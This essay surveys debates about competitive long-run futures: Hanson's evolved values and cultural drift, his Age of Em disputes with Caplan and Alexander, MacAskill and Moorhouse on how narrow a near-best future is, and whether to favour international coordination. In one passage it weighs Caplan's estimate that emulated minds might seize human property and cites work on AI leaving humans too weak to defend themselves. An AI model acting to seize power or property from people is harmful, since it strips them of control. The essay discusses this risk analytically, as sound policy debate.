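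The correlation also depends on the kind of competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits much of human progress to competition without coercion, which lowers firms' costs and favours true or useful ideas. Competition through threats favours callous groups, because a group that values many lives, including its own members', can't credibly threaten to destroy them. If AI made it easier to find compromising information and plan extortion, power might move towards the groups that care least. Peaceful competition can also erode value when it rewards firms for automating something people would rather keep, though somebody usually wants the product.

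### Hanson's defence of evolved values

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly that they want more descendants. People today have a jumble of desires that helped their ancestors reproduce in particular surroundings, whereas a creature that knew it wanted descendants could pursue that aim in any surroundings. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, though he has long been used to the idea that our distant descendants will be weird.

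He asks people who make sacrifices for civilisation to think about who will make them later. Suppose half of a population is willing to build bridges for everyone's benefit, and the builders leave 10% fewer descendants per generation than the rest. If their children inherit the same willingness, builders make up only 26% of the population after ten generations, so the extra bridges built now lead to fewer being built later.

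That calculation leaves out imitation. Monks have no children, but monasteries have lasted for centuries by recruiting from outside. Hanson answers that a habit can't keep spreading if whatever spreads it is in decline, so monasteries depend on a surrounding society that does have children. This seems right, but a good deal of self-sacrifice could still survive inside a society that is growing for other reasons.

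Hanson later wrote, in Overcoming Bias' *More On Evolved Values*, that he expected evolved values to be closer to ours than he had thought. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who states values to make a good impression and attract allies. Creatures that evolved to seek descendants might therefore profess many different ideals, as people do. This is only limited reassurance, because on this account professed ideals serve more to win friends than to guide decisions.

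Hanson would accept evolved values partly because he thinks a government strong enough to stop evolution would not be worth its drawbacks, and would succeed only until it met expanding aliens. He also doubts that people can appeal to anything better than evolution. Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, from October 2026, describes "folk morality" as the belief that the same moral rules apply to everyone and that humanity is gradually discovering them. Hanson says experts should know better. In his view, morals vary between cultures and selection keeps the ones that help a culture survive, so they do not converge on the truth.

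How people came to hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Evolution also gave people the ability to count, and arithmetic is still correct. Even if there are no moral truths, someone can prefer their own values to whichever values win. Hanson partly allows for this in Overcoming Bias' *Overcoming Sincere Prestige Bias*, where he says that adaptation needn't be our only value, but that no value lasts long outside a fairly adaptive package. He compares the situation to having an hour to pack one suitcase before an invasion, when what goes in matters but packing and leaving matters more. This is a good reason to make one's values durable, but not to welcome whatever replaces them.

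### Can protected values last?

Hanson's more serious challenge is that protecting a society from selection might not preserve its values either, because of cultural drift. According to *More Fatal Conceits* on Overcoming Bias, this drift affects the parts of a culture that only large groups can vary. A firm can test a new machine by itself, but a new norm about marriage is much harder to test because whole communities have to adopt it and then grow or shrink as a result. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that it is hard to see how there could have been enough of this selection to support how fast values now change, and he attributes much of the change to activists.

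He adds in Overcoming Bias' *The Past And Future Of Good And Evil* that the strongest selection has come from parts of life that people consider harsh or selfish, such as war in the farming era and capitalism in the industrial one. He thinks parts of life sheltered from such pressure have probably drifted into habits that don't help societies survive. He expects our civilisation to fall as a result, and its successor to reject much of what we hold dear. If he is right, people can't keep their present values by suppressing competition, and will lose more of them later unless they adjust them now.

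The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Hanson infers drift mostly from the lack of any process that could have prevented it, and low birth rates are the clearest symptom. A maladaptive society also isn't necessarily a bad one to live in. People in some of the societies whose values have changed fastest are among the richest and longest-lived in history. One could agree with Hanson that such a society won't last and still think its members are better off than their ancestors.

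### What would life be like in the Age of Em?

Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the most detailed description of a competitive future, and its critics disagree about what would happen and whether it would be good. The book forecasts what is likely if no one makes a special effort to avoid it, according to a passage Caplan quotes in his release-day review for Econlib, so the forecast isn't a recommendation.

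Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by Scott Alexander, describes an economy of emulations, or ems, in which a company that needs a thousand programmers could hire one excellent programmer and run a thousand copies. This is why wages would be so low. An em might spend every day on holiday while its employer makes 1,000 copies of it each morning, works them for a day and deletes them. Every copy would remember a life of leisure, although about 99.9% of the company's ems would be working at any moment.

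Hanson doesn't think such lives would be miserable. Poor ems needn't feel hunger, pain or sickness, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but many would own investments in an economy that he expects to double about every month. At that rate, $10,000 would become roughly $41 million in a year. The era might last only a year or two, which fast ems would experience as thousands of years.

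Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) with ten criticisms. According to Hanson, Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious, so he cares most about how biological humans would fare. As Hanson describes it, they would fare wonderfully, like shareholders whose employees do all the work. Caplan doubts that this would last. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed per human year, the risk would be about 40% a year. Hanson answered on Econlib that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

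Caplan's calculation treats each generation as an independent risk. If the danger depended mainly on whether the original laws protected humans, getting through the first few generations safely would be a good sign, and the total risk would be much lower. The worry also extends beyond ems. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), who considered whether AI that replaced workers and multiplied quickly could make necessities unaffordable for people and leave them too weak to defend their property.

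Caplan also expects ems to be slaves. Their owners would copy the most docile workers and could motivate them with threats of pain. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that slavery has been rare in history and that neither slavery nor docility is especially productive today. Caplan's best reply is that modern employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they produced a bomb under fear of execution. Hanson points out that the first brain scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That might protect the first volunteers, but whoever held their copies later wouldn't necessarily have to treat them decently.

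Hanson and Caplan tried to measure their disagreement by having Caplan check passages from five random pages of Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Caplan judged 80% of what he checked wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages and counted 12 real disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Half of those 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots, so the percentages mostly count one dispute several times.

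Alexander accepts most of Hanson's predictions but objects to the result. He concedes that if selection left only people who loved working eighteen hours a day, it would be hard to fault their world by the utilitarian standard of how happy everyone was. But *Brave New World* also has contented citizens and full employment. Alexander knows his values are provincial and would defend them anyway.

Alexander also expects worse to follow. Employers could adjust ems with simulated stimulants until their minds never wandered, or take control of the parts of their minds that produce pleasure. Researchers could try each change on thousands of copies and keep the ones that worked, which no slave owner in history could do. In the most extreme case, he imagines companies run by algorithms that sell only to other such companies, much like Bostrom's uninhabited society.

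Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that much of what Alexander wants to protect is useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love can help people form and keep relationships. Alexander held a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays on the side, and Hanson thinks an em economy would want many copies of him much as he is.

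A reader replied that no company would refuse an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power. After twenty such savings, the em would run on about 12% of the original computing power, and it is hard to believe that everything Alexander values would survive all twenty. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. That leaves Alexander's main worry unanswered, because an evolutionary future is a long-run outcome. Better evidence about productivity would show which traits survive, but people would still have to decide whether a life of happy, uninterrupted work is good.

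### How hard is it to reach a near-best future?

So far we have assumed that people who controlled the future would know what to do with it. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a future close to the best possible one is a narrow target, because a society can do well in most ways and still lose most of the available value through a single moral mistake. For example, a rich and free civilisation might mistreat its digital minds without realising that they could suffer.

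Suppose the value of a future is the product of its scores on five separate matters. A score of 80% on each gives only 33% of the best possible value. Perfect scores on four and 10% on the fifth give 10%.

This counts against unrestrained competition, which doesn't select for the right values. It also counts against a single government with fixed goals, which might be the wrong ones, because nobody else would be free to try different goals. Dividing the world among independent groups doesn't solve the problem by itself. If any set of values has a 10% chance of being right, a single government has a 10% chance of using all resources well. With ten equal groups whose values are unrelated, there is a 65% chance that at least one is right, but each controls only a tenth of the resources, so the expected share used well is still 10%.

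MacAskill and Moorhouse favour trade between groups, which could change that. If a group that cared about digital minds could pay the others to treat them well, its correct view would do some good everywhere, even where others didn't share it. Such trade requires several groups that can bargain and some way to stop them from making threats, so the argument favours a world with many values and a few well-enforced rules over either a free-for-all or a government that decides everything.

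People who think a safe, free and prosperous society is close to the best possible will count many more futures as good enough, including many governed ones and perhaps some competitive ones. For them, avoiding cruelty and tyranny would matter more than reaching the very best outcome.

### Which safeguards to work on first

Assadi doubts that any effort would do much to prevent value erosion, and warns that trying might make other dangers worse. A push for world government could end in the permanent tyranny that Caplan fears. Suppose a campaign lowers the chance of an evolutionary future by 5 percentage points, raising the chance of a good chosen future worth 100 by 4 points and the chance of a tyranny worth 0 by 1 point. If the evolutionary future would have been worth 40, the campaign raises expected value by 2. If it would have been worth 80, the campaign leaves expected value unchanged.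 If the tyranny is instead worth −100, the campaign raises expected value by only 1 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second.

In a footnote, Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among independent powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson advises improving methods of governance first. This is attractive because a city or company can test a new way of making decisions at little risk to others, who can copy it if it works. But such tests don't restrain competition in the meantime, and nobody knows how long they will take to produce a method good enough for a world government.

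Agreements can start sooner because they can be narrow. Forethought suggests that new space laws include a clause requiring international consent for travel beyond the solar system or claims to anything found there. Hardly anyone expects to make such a trip soon, so few would have much reason to oppose the clause now. Even hostile countries can become partners, as Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s. Agreements among several countries also leave each with some power to resist the others. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry, which could give them a say in how the United States uses advanced AI.

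An agreement can still concentrate power. Forethought considers a deal in which China lets the United States develop superintelligence alone, in return for a share of the benefits and guarantees of China's sovereignty. If the guarantees failed, the agreement would have created the dominant power it was meant to restrain. MacAskill therefore prefers that any leading country divide control among several companies, or that the lead go to a coalition of democracies or a fully global project.

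On balance, the case for starting with coordination is stronger. A bad treaty is usually easier to leave than a bad world government, and a good treaty would allow time for the experiments Hanson wants. The main exception is an agreement that gives one member a decisive lead, because the others might never be able to withdraw. Starting with coordination also makes sense for people who are unsure how to value an evolutionary future. If settling other stars would take a billion years, waiting a century for an agreement would take only 0.00001% of that time.
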